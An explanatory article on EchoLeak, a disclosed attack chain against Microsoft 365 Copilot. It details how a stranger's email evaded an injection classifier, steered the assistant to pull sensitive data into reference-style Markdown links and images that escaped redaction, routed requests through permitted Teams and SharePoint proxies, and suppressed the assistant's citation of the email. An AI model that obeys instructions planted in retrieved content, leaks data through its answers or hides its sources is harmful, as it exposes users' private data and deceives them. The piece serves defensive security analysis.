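# EchoLeak: how reference-style Markdown links got past link redaction in Microsoft 365 Copilot

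## Microsoft 365 Copilot, injected emails and the reason for redacting links

EchoLeak is a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own emails, files and chats. The flaws let an outsider send an employee an ordinary-looking email and then collect that employee's private data on an outside server through Copilot's answers. Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the chain and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

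According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft fixed the flaws in May 2025, and they were publicly disclosed on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaws share one number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and GCVE's entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), records no exploitation.

### How Copilot answers a question

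A language model can't answer questions about last week's budget meeting unless it is given information about the meeting, so Copilot looks for that information first. According to Microsoft, when a user types a question in an app such as Word, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. It adds what it finds to the question, sends both to the model, and returns the model's response to the app. Microsoft calls the lookup "grounding", and the general name for the design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

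If an employee asks when the Lisbon office is moving, Copilot might find two emails and a planning document, then give the model passages from all three along with the question. Everything the model receives at that moment is its context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of the Aim Labs team, says the context could include the earlier conversation, whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

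The model writes its answer in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images. Software called a renderer then converts the Markdown into the page the user sees, turning a string of brackets and other characters into a clickable link. The browser can therefore act on parts of the model's output as well as display them as text.

Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open, and Microsoft presents this as a limit on the damage an attack through Copilot can do. The limit is real, but a finance director, for example, may have access to a lot of private data. It also does not prevent EchoLeak, because the attacker never logs in or asks Copilot anything, and the search for private data runs in the victim's session with the victim's permissions.

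### How an outsider's email becomes an instruction

Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone with an employee's address can email them. According to *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), a guide for administrators from Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft Search indexes the text of the incoming message, including any text the sender has hidden in the body or an attachment, and Copilot can then draw on it for an answer. Copilot can also read shared mailboxes to which the user has delegate access, so emails sent to those mailboxes can reach it too.

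If a later question leads Copilot to retrieve the email, its text goes into the context. Microsoft (2025) explains that an application of this kind combines the outside text with the user's prompt and gives the result to the model as input. The model may then treat a sentence in the email as a request to carry out. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if the user had given them. The email needs no attachment or special format, and a plain text file would also work.

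A model may obey a stranger's email because it is built to follow instructions in ordinary language and cannot reliably weigh them by where they came from. The user's question, company documents and the stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces both to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) points out that developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but nothing equivalent for prompt injection.

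*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection two years before EchoLeak and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. It named email as a delivery route and sketched an attack in which a personal assistant reads a message and then gives away its owner's data. It also counted Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products whose makers were adding language models faster than adequate safeguards.

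Aim Labs called EchoLeak a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to click anything or make any other mistake. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral assume in their threat model that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work. This is a reasonable assumption about anyone whose employer pays for the product, and Aim Labs wrote its test email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many everyday subjects.

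### The XPIA classifier and the missed email

Microsoft had a filter, the XPIA classifier, meant to stop injection attacks before they reached the model. The classifier reads incoming content and estimates whether it contains a "cross-prompt injection attack" (XPIA), Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft describes this as an attack in which a well-meaning user asks an AI system to process a harmless-looking document, such as an email, that a third party has poisoned.

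According to Ravia, getting past the classifier was easy. Aim Labs worded its email as though the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Reddy and Gujral expect that the classifier would have flagged a cruder email that openly addressed Copilot and told it to ignore its earlier instructions.

The gap in the training data is only part of the difficulty, because office mail consists largely of requests. "Send me the signed contract before Friday" is an instruction, and a filter that blocked every such message would also block much of the mail Copilot is meant to read. Aim Labs' email was dangerous because Copilot would eventually read it, and very little in the wording revealed that. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, while the possible topics, tones and languages are practically endless, and calls detecting such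 an email inherently difficult but not impossible.

Microsoft itself describes classifiers as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, rather than deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It calls detecting indirect prompt injection with certainty "an open research challenge". Willison is harsher about commercial filters that advertise a 95 per cent catch rate. He considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through.

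### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs thought "prompt injection" was too broad a label for what its email did, and proposed the narrower term "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as a case where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the organisation should not have the privileges needed to access internal documents, but once both are in the same context, the email's instructions can make the model pick out the most sensitive information there.

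Ravia argues from the history of software security that the term would be useful in practice. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Once engineers had singled out one variety, the stack overflow, they could design a specific defence for it. This was the stack canary, a known value placed in memory so that any change to it reveals the overflow. Ravia hopes that a precise name for this variety of injection will likewise help people build guardrails that work while the model is running, and Aim Labs had one of its own to offer.

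On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) saw no new pattern and no need for a new term, since models have never been able to take account of a token's source once they are processing it. He is right that earlier data thefts by injection also fit the definition. The stack canary comparison also somewhat overstates the new term's value. A canary works because an overflow leaves a physical trace in memory, but a scope violation leaves none unless the system has recorded which words came from whom, and that record is lost when an application joins everything into one text. Still, unlike "prompt injection", the term describes what a defence would have to look for, namely outside text being used to reach inside data.

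### How a web address carries data

An instruction to find a secret is worth little to an attacker who cannot see the answer. Copilot shows its replies only to the user, so the attacker needs exfiltration, a way of moving the data out. A web address is enough. Here is a harmless link in Markdown's usual inline form, in which the address stands directly after the text:

`[Project notes](https://example.com/notes?item=blue-teapot)`

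The user sees only the words "Project notes" on the rendered page. The part of the address after the question mark is the query string, which websites commonly use for search terms and page numbers. When someone clicks the link, the browser requests the full address, and whoever runs the server at example.com can log all of it, including "blue-teapot", even if no page called "notes" exists there. If a model had put a line from a confidential file where "blue-teapot" is, the log would contain that line.

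The model only writes text, and the victim's browser sends the data, so a ban on Copilot sending emails autonomously would not help. Microsoft notes that the data can also sit in the path of the address or in a subdomain, encoded so that a person would not recognise it at a glance. An image address works the same way, except that the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, without waiting for a click.

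### Leaks through links and images before 2025

Researchers demonstrated this kind of theft within months of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko showed that a web page could add instructions to text that a visitor copied from it (Willison, 2023). If the visitor pasted that text into ChatGPT, the reply would include a one-pixel image whose URL contained data from the chat. OpenAI began to mitigate the problem only that December. Willison (2023) found the fix a little odd because it checked whether each image was "safe" instead of blocking all images from outside domains. Rehberger reports that the mobile apps remained vulnerable.

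Microsoft's own chatbot had the same flaw that spring. *Bing Chat*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how a comment or advertisement on a web page could take over Bing Chat when a user asked about the page. The chatbot could then be made to display an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the conversation. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it, apparently in part by restricting which sites the browser could load images from. By the end of 2024, he had listed eleven products that had leaked data through images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

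Attackers had been using images to leak chat data without a click for two years when Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind. Ravia claims a narrower difference, which seems fair. In the earlier cases, the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious content or the attacker could take only certain data, whereas EchoLeak needed only an email in the user's mailbox.

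Links that a user has to click can also leak data. In December 2023 Rehberger found that Amazon Q for Business, Amazon's assistant for companies, could produce a "sign in" link with chat data in its address. Amazon responded within the month by replacing addresses with a short notice. Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* compares the fix to Microsoft 365 Chat, which was already telling users that it had removed a URL for privacy reasons. Microsoft therefore had some form of link redaction, the removal of external links and images from an answer before the user can use them, by about the start of 2024.

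Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* documents an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Rehberger reported in full on 10 February 2024. An email or shared document carried instructions that made Copilot search the user's mailbox for more messages. Copilot then wrote their contents into a link as invisible Unicode characters, so the user saw a harmless-looking address to click. In the demonstrations, the attack extracted sales figures and login codes. Microsoft had closed an earlier report about the invisible characters as low severity one day after receiving it.

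It is unclear how a clickable outside link appeared if Copilot was already removing URLs. Perhaps the removal covered only some of Copilot's apps, or only some ways of writing a link. By 2 July 2024 the attack had stopped working, and Copilot no longer seemed to render links. Rehberger asked Microsoft for details of the fix so that others could learn from it, but got no reply.

Redacting that many links removed some that people wanted in their answers. In May 2025, the month EchoLeak was fixed, Microsoft announced in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* (Gandhi, 2025) that Copilot Chat would stop redacting links found in the material it had retrieved for an answer, and would check a link's reputation when the user clicked it.

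### The lethal trifecta

In Willison's general account, a system becomes open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three. Access to private data is central to the product, untrusted content arrives in any mailbox that accepts mail from strangers, and the links and images in Copilot's rendered answers could carry data out.

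Removing any one of these would stop the theft, but some are harder to give up than others. Copilot without private data would be an ordinary chatbot. Keeping out untrusted content is at least conceivable, and Microsoft has moved in that direction since EchoLeak. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a new filter, in public preview in the summer of 2026, that quarantines emails containing prompt injections before they reach a mailbox. This filter is another detector, so it has the same kinds of weaknesses. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a blunter setting that keeps all external email out of Copilot's answers. The setting is off by default and is now due for general release in June 2027. Switching it on would make Copilot much less useful to a firm whose clients write to it by email.

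Willison observes that vendors have usually responded by blocking the route by which data leaves. Link redaction does this by keeping stolen data out of working links and images, even if a malicious email reaches the model and the model follows its instructions. Microsoft likewise assumes that some injections will succeed, designs its systems so that they do no harm, and counts the blocking of untrusted links among its deterministic defences. This defence works only on links that the filter recognises, and Copilot's filter did not recognise links in Markdown's less familiar reference style.

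## How reference-style links got past the redaction

Markdown has several ways to write a link, partly because its inventor, John Gruber, wanted the raw text to be pleasant to read. He released Markdown in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, as a description of the syntax and a script that converted the text to HTML, the language of web pages. A long web address in the middle of a sentence is ugly, so Gruber included reference-style links, which let writers move the address to its own line and leave a short label in its place.

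Gruber's description of Markdown left many details open, and the dozens of programs that later implemented it handled those details differently. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2021) gives exact rules, with several hundred examples that also serve as tests. Copilot's renderer may have departed from CommonMark in places, but the spec includes every form that Aim Labs used against Copilot.

### The inline form and the three reference forms

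A Markdown link needs some visible text and a destination. In an inline link, the destination follows the text in parentheses, with no space between the closing square bracket and the opening parenthesis. In a reference link, a label connects the text to a separate line, the link reference definition, which holds the address:

```
The [Project notes][ref] are ready for review.

[ref]: https://example.com/notes?item=blue-teapot
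```

The user sees the sentence "The Project notes are ready for review", with two clickable words. The link definition does not appear on the page.

This is a full reference link, with the text in one pair of brackets and the label in another. If the label is the same as the text, the writer can leave the second pair empty, as in `[Project notes][]`, which is a collapsed reference link. Dropping the empty pair gives a shortcut reference link, `[Project notes]`. MacFarlane defines both shorter forms as equivalent to writing the same words in both pairs of brackets, so the renderer looks for a definition with a matching label in all three cases.

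Gruber introduced the shortcut form in a beta version of the script but never added it to the official description, so a programmer working only from that description would not have known that text in a single pair of brackets could be a link.

Images use the same syntax as links, with an exclamation mark in front. The words in brackets become the image's description, which browsers use when they cannot show the picture. The address goes either in parentheses, as in an inline link, or in a definition elsewhere, using any of the three reference forms.

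### Why the renderer has to read the whole text first

A definition can come before or after the link that uses it, and it applies to the whole document even if it is inside a quotation or a list. Matching ignores capitalization and extra spaces, so `[PROJECT notes]` matches a definition for "Project notes". A definition cannot interrupt a paragraph, which is why the example above has a blank line before it. Text inside a code block does not count as a definition.

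Nobody can tell from the characters `[Project notes]` alone whether they form a link. They do so only if the document has a matching definition that gives the address, which could be forty lines further down. Otherwise, they are ordinary words in square brackets.

MacFarlane describes a renderer that handles this in two steps. It first reads the text line by line, identifying paragraphs, lists, quotations and so on, and collecting the definitions. It works out the links inside each paragraph only in the second step, because the list of definitions isn't complete until the first step ends.

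A filter that examines one paragraph at a time would miss a reference-style link even if it applied Markdown's grammar perfectly. The link text is in one paragraph and the address is in a separate definition, which displays nothing on its own. Under Markdown's rules, neither piece is a link by itself. The same problem arises when a chat product shows an answer while the model is still writing it, since the link text may arrive before its definition.

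### Which forms Copilot left in place

Copilot's redaction was meant to leave only links to safe destinations, such as the organisation's internal pages. Aim Labs found that it removed external links written in the inline form, but that reference-style links reached the user intact, whether full, collapsed or shortcut.

They got a similar result with external images, which Copilot removed in the inline form but left in place in the full and collapsed reference forms. Ravia shows the variants as examples without naming them, so the names in this table are CommonMark's.

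| Form | How the link looks | External links | External images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | `[Project notes](address)` | Removed | Removed |
| Full reference | `[Project notes][ref]` | Not removed | Not removed |
| Collapsed reference | `[Project notes][]` | Not removed | Not removed |
| Shortcut reference | `[Project notes]` | Not removed | No result reported |

Ravia does not list the shortcut image, `![Project notes]`, although CommonMark allows it. It probably would have got past the redaction too, since the shortcut link did. An attacker would have had little need for it, because one working form is enough.

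Willison (2025) credited Microsoft with rendering inline links only when they led to approved internal targets. An allowlist like this defends well against unknown domains, but it can block only the addresses that the software checks against it. Copilot's redaction seems to have failed before that check, at finding the reference-style links.

### One link written four ways

The difference is easy to see with a harmless answer that contains the same link in all four forms:

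```
[Project notes](https://example.com/notes?item=blue-teapot)

[Project notes][ref]

[Project notes][]

[Project notes]

[ref]: https://example.com/notes?item=blue-teapot
[Project notes]: https://example.com/notes?item=blue-teapot
```

A CommonMark renderer turns this into four identical links, one below the other. Each has the text "Project notes" and leads to the same address at example.com. The last two lines do not appear on the page.

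Suppose the company wants to block example.com, and a programmer writes a filter that searches for the inline pattern, which is text in square brackets followed immediately by an address in parentheses. The search matches only the first line, because no other line contains a parenthesis. The filter removes that link, and the user gets a page with three working links to example.com.

Now suppose the filter parses the whole answer as the renderer does. It collects the two definitions, finds four links, and looks up where each one leads. The differences in notation no longer matter, because the filter has a list of destinations, all at example.com. A single rule blocking that domain catches all four links.

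A programmer could instead keep the pattern filter and add more patterns. That would help, but the list gets long. Even an inline link can have angle brackets around the address, parentheses within it, or a title after it, and a carelessly written pattern can miss any of these. CommonMark also has autolinks, which are addresses between angle brackets with no separate text. GitHub's version of Markdown also makes a bare address clickable if it begins with "http://", "https://" or "www.". Ravia does not report whether Copilot removed links written in these ways.

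Searching the raw answer for "https://" would find both definitions in the example, but it would miss GitHub's "www." links because the renderer adds the "http://". CommonMark also lets an author write characters in an address as numeric codes, which the renderer decodes, so the address in the raw text may differ from the one the browser opens.

### When a filter and a renderer disagree

The general fault is that two programs parse the same text differently, which security researchers call a parser differential. The consequences depend on which program finds more links. If a filter treats an address in a code sample as a link and deletes it, this may annoy a programmer, but no data leaks. If the renderer makes a link from text that the filter treated as plain, the user gets a working link that has not been checked.

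Such disagreements are likely with Markdown because its implementations differ. MacFarlane points out that nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error, so people often don't notice the differences straight away. A program that receives strange Markdown still displays something, and the result usually looks fine.

Parsing the answer is therefore not quite enough if the filter and the renderer follow different rules. For example, Gruber's description didn't say what to do when a document defines the same label twice. CommonMark uses the first definition, but a filter's programmer might assume that later definitions replace earlier ones. If an answer defined "ref" first with an outside address and then with an internal one, that filter would approve the link based on the internal address, but a CommonMark renderer would send the user to the outside one.

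Websites had the same problem with HTML long before chatbots. A site that lets visitors post HTML has to remove any scripts first, or one visitor's code will run in another's browser. Some early filters searched for script tags, but browsers also run code from other places, such as an attribute containing code to run when an image fails to load. Later sanitisers parsed the HTML, but researchers still got past some of them because browsers repair malformed HTML instead of rejecting it, and those repairs could turn a fragment the sanitiser had allowed into a script.

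The Markdown case is simpler because reference links are valid Markdown and don't rely on malformed text or browser quirks. GitHub avoids this version of the problem by converting Markdown to HTML before sanitising it, so inline and reference links are already the same kind of HTML link when the sanitiser runs.

### What Aim Labs observed and what others inferred

Aim Labs could see which links were removed from Copilot's answers, but not why, because Microsoft has not published the filter's code. The most likely explanation is that the filter searched for the inline pattern and had no rule for the reference style, but this is an inference.

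Several writers state this with more confidence. Ravia writes that Microsoft did not recognise reference-style links. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft had coded the filter to redact inline links and that it failed to recognise reference-style ones. Willison writes that Microsoft had forgotten to apply the filter to Markdown's lesser-known link format. These are not three independent pieces of evidence, because Reddy and Gujral, like Willison, were interpreting Aim Labs' findings. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that they worked entirely from public data, did not reproduce the attack, and had to infer some of their conclusions because the filters are proprietary.

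Other designs would have produced the same results. Microsoft's filter may have run a real Markdown parser on one piece of the answer at a time, in which case it would have found no link in either the piece with the text or the piece with the definition. It may also have used a parser whose rules differed from the renderer's, or one with reference links switched off.

All three reference forms of a link got through, as did both reference forms that Ravia lists for images. If Microsoft's engineers had written a rule for each form and overlooked an obscure one, they would probably still have covered the full reference link, which is the most explicit of the three. It seems more likely that the filter never connected labels with definitions. Either a missing pattern or parsing in pieces could explain this, and the published tests can't distinguish between them. Testing an autolink or an unusually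 written inline link might have done so, since a pattern filter could easily miss those, while a parser working in pieces would still find them.

The repair for a similar filter depends on the cause. If the filter lacks a pattern for link definitions, adding one would address the problem, but a filter that parses the answer in pieces needs to receive the complete answer.

### A link that still needed a click

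Reference-style links gave Aim Labs its first complete chain, from the injected email to a working link that carried private data in its address. They were harder for the model to write than inline links because the label and its matching definition go in separate places. This is still easy for a capable model, and Ravia notes that the ability that made Copilot useful at work also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions.

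Reddy and Gujral give the example of an answer about a project milestone that includes a link labelled "this document". The visible text doesn't show the link's address. An employee might well click it, because links to documents are normal in a workplace assistant's answers, and Copilot was supposed to have removed any link that led outside the company.

However, the data leaked only if the employee clicked the link. An employee who checked the address first might have noticed the unfamiliar domain.

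## From a link to an automatic leak, and Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs got rid of the click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link, since browsers request images as soon as they display a page. A harmless answer might contain this:

```
The budget is on track.

![Budget chart][chart]

[chart]: https://example.com/chart.png?item=blue-teapot
```

When the answer appears, the browser requests the chart from example.com, and the server logs "blue-teapot". If the server sends nothing back, the user sees a broken-image icon or the words "Budget chart". Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen no other sign on the screen that data had left.

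Copilot's redaction missed reference-style images as well as links, but the first images Aim Labs tried leaked nothing because the browser blocked them.

### Copilot's Content Security Policy

The browser was following Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP), which is sent with a web page and lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other resources. The browser checks an image's address against this list before requesting the image. If the site isn't listed, the browser sends no request, so "blue-teapot" would never leave the user's computer.

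Unlike link redaction, a CSP applies regardless of which style of Markdown the model used, because the browser checks the address after the renderer has turned the Markdown into a web page. But a CSP doesn't control where people go when they click ordinary links, so it didn't stop Aim Labs' clickable link.

Ravia reproduces the part of the policy that covers images. Without duplicates, the list has 29 entries, almost all connected with Microsoft's own services. Eleven begin with a wildcard, which permits every subdomain of a site. Willison called the list "pretty wide", though some of that width was probably hard to avoid because Copilot draws on many Microsoft services.

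The weakness was that some of the permitted services could contact other servers. A browser applies the CSP only to requests it makes itself, so the CSP didn't cover requests from those services.

### The SharePoint and Teams routes

Aim Labs started with SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and shared files. Each customer has its own SharePoint address, and a wildcard in Copilot's CSP covered all of them, so an attacker could get a permitted address by signing up as a customer. The attacker could then make the browser send a secret to SharePoint but could not read it there because, according to Ravia, SharePoint no longer lets customers run their own code on its servers or pass data from a page's address to Microsoft's automation tools.

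The team found a SharePoint feature that fetches outside content to embed in a site. The CSP allowed the victim's browser to contact SharePoint, which would then contact the attacker's server at an address containing the private data. This worked only if the victim had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Some employees regularly accept such invitations from clients and suppliers, but many would ignore one from a stranger.

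Teams, Microsoft's app for chat and meetings, offered a route that didn't require an invitation. When someone posts a link in Teams, the app can show a preview with a picture from the linked page. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites a Microsoft employee's explanation that Teams retrieves and stores these pictures through a proxy, a server that makes requests for other computers. Copilot's CSP permitted the proxy's address, so the victim's browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server. The data reached that server as soon as Copilot displayed its answer.

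Such a proxy makes sense in a chat app because it can keep an outside website from learning the network address of everyone who sees a preview. Allowing it on Copilot's page caused the problem, because a stranger's email could determine which URL the proxy fetched there.

Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to any site named in the address. But browsers check an image against the CSP again after a redirect, so a plain redirect to the attacker's server would have failed. Ravia describes Microsoft's server making the outside request itself, which fits SC Media's account of the proxy and explains why the CSP didn't stop the request. This difference matters to anyone repairing a similar product. A server also made the outside request in SearchLeak, a later attack on Copilot that Taler describes.

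### How far each stage took the attacker

The table follows the order in which Aim Labs built the attack. The last column describes the attacker's position if the chain had stopped at that step.

| Stage | Control in place | Why it failed | If the chain had stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters Copilot's context | XPIA classifier | The email read like a request to a person | The attacker influences an answer but cannot see it |
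| The answer contains an outside link | Link redaction | Copilot left reference-style links in place | The attacker gets data if the victim clicks |
| The answer contains an outside image | Link redaction | Copilot left reference-style images in place | The browser refuses to load the image, so the attacker still needs a click on a link |
| The browser requests an image through SharePoint | CSP | A permitted SharePoint service fetched outside addresses | The attacker gets data from victims who have accepted an invitation |
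| The browser requests an image through Teams | CSP | A permitted Teams service fetched outside addresses without an invitation | The attacker gets data as soon as the answer appears |

To leak data without a click, an attacker had to get an image past Copilot's redaction and load it through a proxy that the CSP permitted. Aim Labs found ways to do both. Fixing either control would have left the attacker relying on the user to click a link.

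The email also contained an instruction that kept Copilot from citing it. Copilot normally cites its sources, so a user puzzled by a broken image could otherwise have found a stranger's email among them. Ravia counts source citation as another guardrail that the attack bypassed.

Accounts differ on how much data an attacker could have taken. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the exposed data could include everything Copilot had access to. Ravia's narrower claim covers only what was in the model's context at the time. By that account, one question would not have exposed a whole mailbox. But the attacker's email would have stayed there, and a later question could presumably have triggered the attack again with different files in the context.

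### Whether EchoLeak was "zero-click" and "first"

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Adir Gruss, co-founder and chief technology officer of Aim Security, comparing EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones. Some of those attacks work as soon as a message arrives, whereas EchoLeak worked only after the victim asked Copilot a relevant question. SC Media notes that the victim asks such a question in Aim Security's demonstration video, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also describes the question as the trigger.

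Goldman instead describes Copilot scanning the user's emails in the background, reading the attacker's message and acting on it, without the user having to ask a question. Ravia's technical account and the video both suggest that the user does have to ask one, so the background scan is probably a simplification for a general audience.

The attack was "zero-click" in that the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. But the attacker couldn't choose when the theft happened, and an employee who never used Copilot was not at risk.

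Aim Labs claims that EchoLeak was the first, but its wording varies. The earlier image leaks disprove the unqualified version in Ravia's summary, which leaves the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first attack on a widely used product that needed no specific user behaviour and did not restrict which data the attacker could take. Willison, who had seen the same kind of theft "in a dozen different products already", called EchoLeak an extended variant of it.

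Rehberger had already demonstrated in 2024 that prompt injection could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless make a bolder claim than Ravia, calling EchoLeak the first known case of anyone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. They write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. EchoLeak was also a demonstration, but Aim Labs added a way to start the theft with an unsolicited email and get it past a classifier, link redaction and a CSP without the user clicking anything.

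Nobody outside Aim Labs has published a reproduction of the attack. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and the news reports rely on Aim Security and Microsoft. Microsoft's response is the best independent support for Aim's account. The company rated the flaw critical, thanked Aim and spent months on a fix, but it has not said which steps of the attack it confirmed.

According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers. Microsoft was in a much better position to know than Aim Labs. Microsoft's documentation describes audit logs of Copilot activity, which customers on the standard plan can keep for up to 180 days, and a hidden mailbox folder that stores Copilot's messages and that compliance administrators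 can search. The company has not explained what it searched or how far back.

### From the report in January to disclosure in June

Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, found the chain in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more related security issues in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. Aim Security waited for the full fix before publishing its research on 11 June.

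By Gruss's count, Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which he described as on the "(very) high side". He attributed some of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of flaw to them. This is plausible, because the attack chain involved Copilot, SharePoint and Teams, and a complete fix might have needed changes to all three.

Ravia's post, now on Cato Networks' website, is dated 31 May 2025, but the public probably first saw it later. Goldman wrote on 11 June that Aim Security had revealed the flaw that day, after giving Fortune the story in advance. Infosecurity Magazine also dates the report to 11 June, Willison linked to it that day, and SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive both date the research and Microsoft's advisory to the same day. The May date could be from a draft, or a mistake made when the post moved to Cato's site.

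The vulnerability's number, CVE-2025-32711, was reserved on 9 April, according to GCVE's copy of the record. That fits a first repair in April, but it is weak evidence because companies often reserve numbers before they know what they will use them for.

### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from eight ratings.

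They agreed on six of these. An attacker could work over the network, faced low complexity, needed no account, needed no action from a user, could do serious harm to confidentiality, and could not make the service unavailable. They disagreed about the other two:

| Rating | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None |

Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different authority controls. Integrity concerns whether an attacker can alter information. Both sets of ratings give 3.9 for how easy the flaw is to exploit, but Microsoft's give 4.7 for impact and the NVD's give 3.6. If the scope is unchanged, CVSS adds the two figures and rounds up to one decimal place. If it has changed, CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08 first:

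- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.288, which rounds up to 9.3

Changing only the scope rating would raise the NVD's score to 8.6. Rating the harm to integrity as low accounts for the rest of the gap.

The record contains no reasons for either choice. Microsoft may have considered that a flaw in Copilot exposed data from separate services such as Exchange and SharePoint, while the NVD may have treated Copilot and those services as one system. Microsoft's integrity rating seems to fit better, because the attacker was able to put content into Copilot's answer.

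Microsoft and the NVD both rated EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, which supports the "zero-click" label, but that rating is more doubtful. CVSS has a separate value for attacks that require a user to do something, and EchoLeak required the user to ask Copilot a question. Counting that question would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5, and neither score would be in the critical range.

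The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added its assessment on 14 June 2025. It recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

### What Microsoft has said about the fix

Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products to mitigate the issue, that customers did not need to act, and that it was adding more layers of defence. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft's advisory described the flaw as "AI command injection", and heise reports that Microsoft published the advisory only for transparency. This is normal for flaws in services that Microsoft runs itself. In *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory about a later Copilot flaw, Microsoft also tells users that it has fully mitigated the problem and that they do not need to act.

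These statements do not show which part of the chain Microsoft fixed. It may have changed the redaction filter to recognise reference-style links, removed sites from the CSP, stopped the SharePoint and Teams services from fetching addresses for Copilot's page, or done all three. Microsoft also has not described what it changed in April or which additional problems it found in May.

If Microsoft had closed only the two proxies, reference-style links would still have leaked data after a click. Repairing only the redaction would have left the proxies allowed by the CSP, so an attacker who found another way to get an image into an answer could have used them.

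A month after the disclosure, Microsoft published a general account of its defences against indirect prompt injection, without mentioning EchoLeak or reference-style Markdown. One defence, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. An application can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole passage. The developer's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, then forbid it to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence and does not report whether Copilot applied it to emails when Aim Labs ran its tests.

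Other measures limit what a successful injection can do. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. That approval step would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot displayed its answer without the user's approval and the browser loaded the image automatically.

Microsoft also writes that it blocked data theft through Markdown images after a report from Rehberger, and later blocked "certain untrusted links". It says it also looks for variants of each reported flaw. Yet in January 2025, Copilot still let through reference-style images, a close variant of inline ones. Either Microsoft had not checked Copilot's redaction for variants, or it had missed a form that Markdown has had from the beginning.

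Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. They give no source, and Microsoft's published accounts do not confirm it. Even if they are right, filtering incoming content is different from fixing how Copilot redacts links in its answers. In EchoLeak the model wrote the link itself. It can do that from plain instructions, even if the email contains no complete link to strip, so Copilot's answers still need to be checked.

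They also mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications. But Ravia knew of nothing an administrator could have configured to prevent EchoLeak, and Microsoft's documented setting for excluding external email did not reach public preview until June 2026. Microsoft originally planned its general release for July 2026 and now plans it for June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

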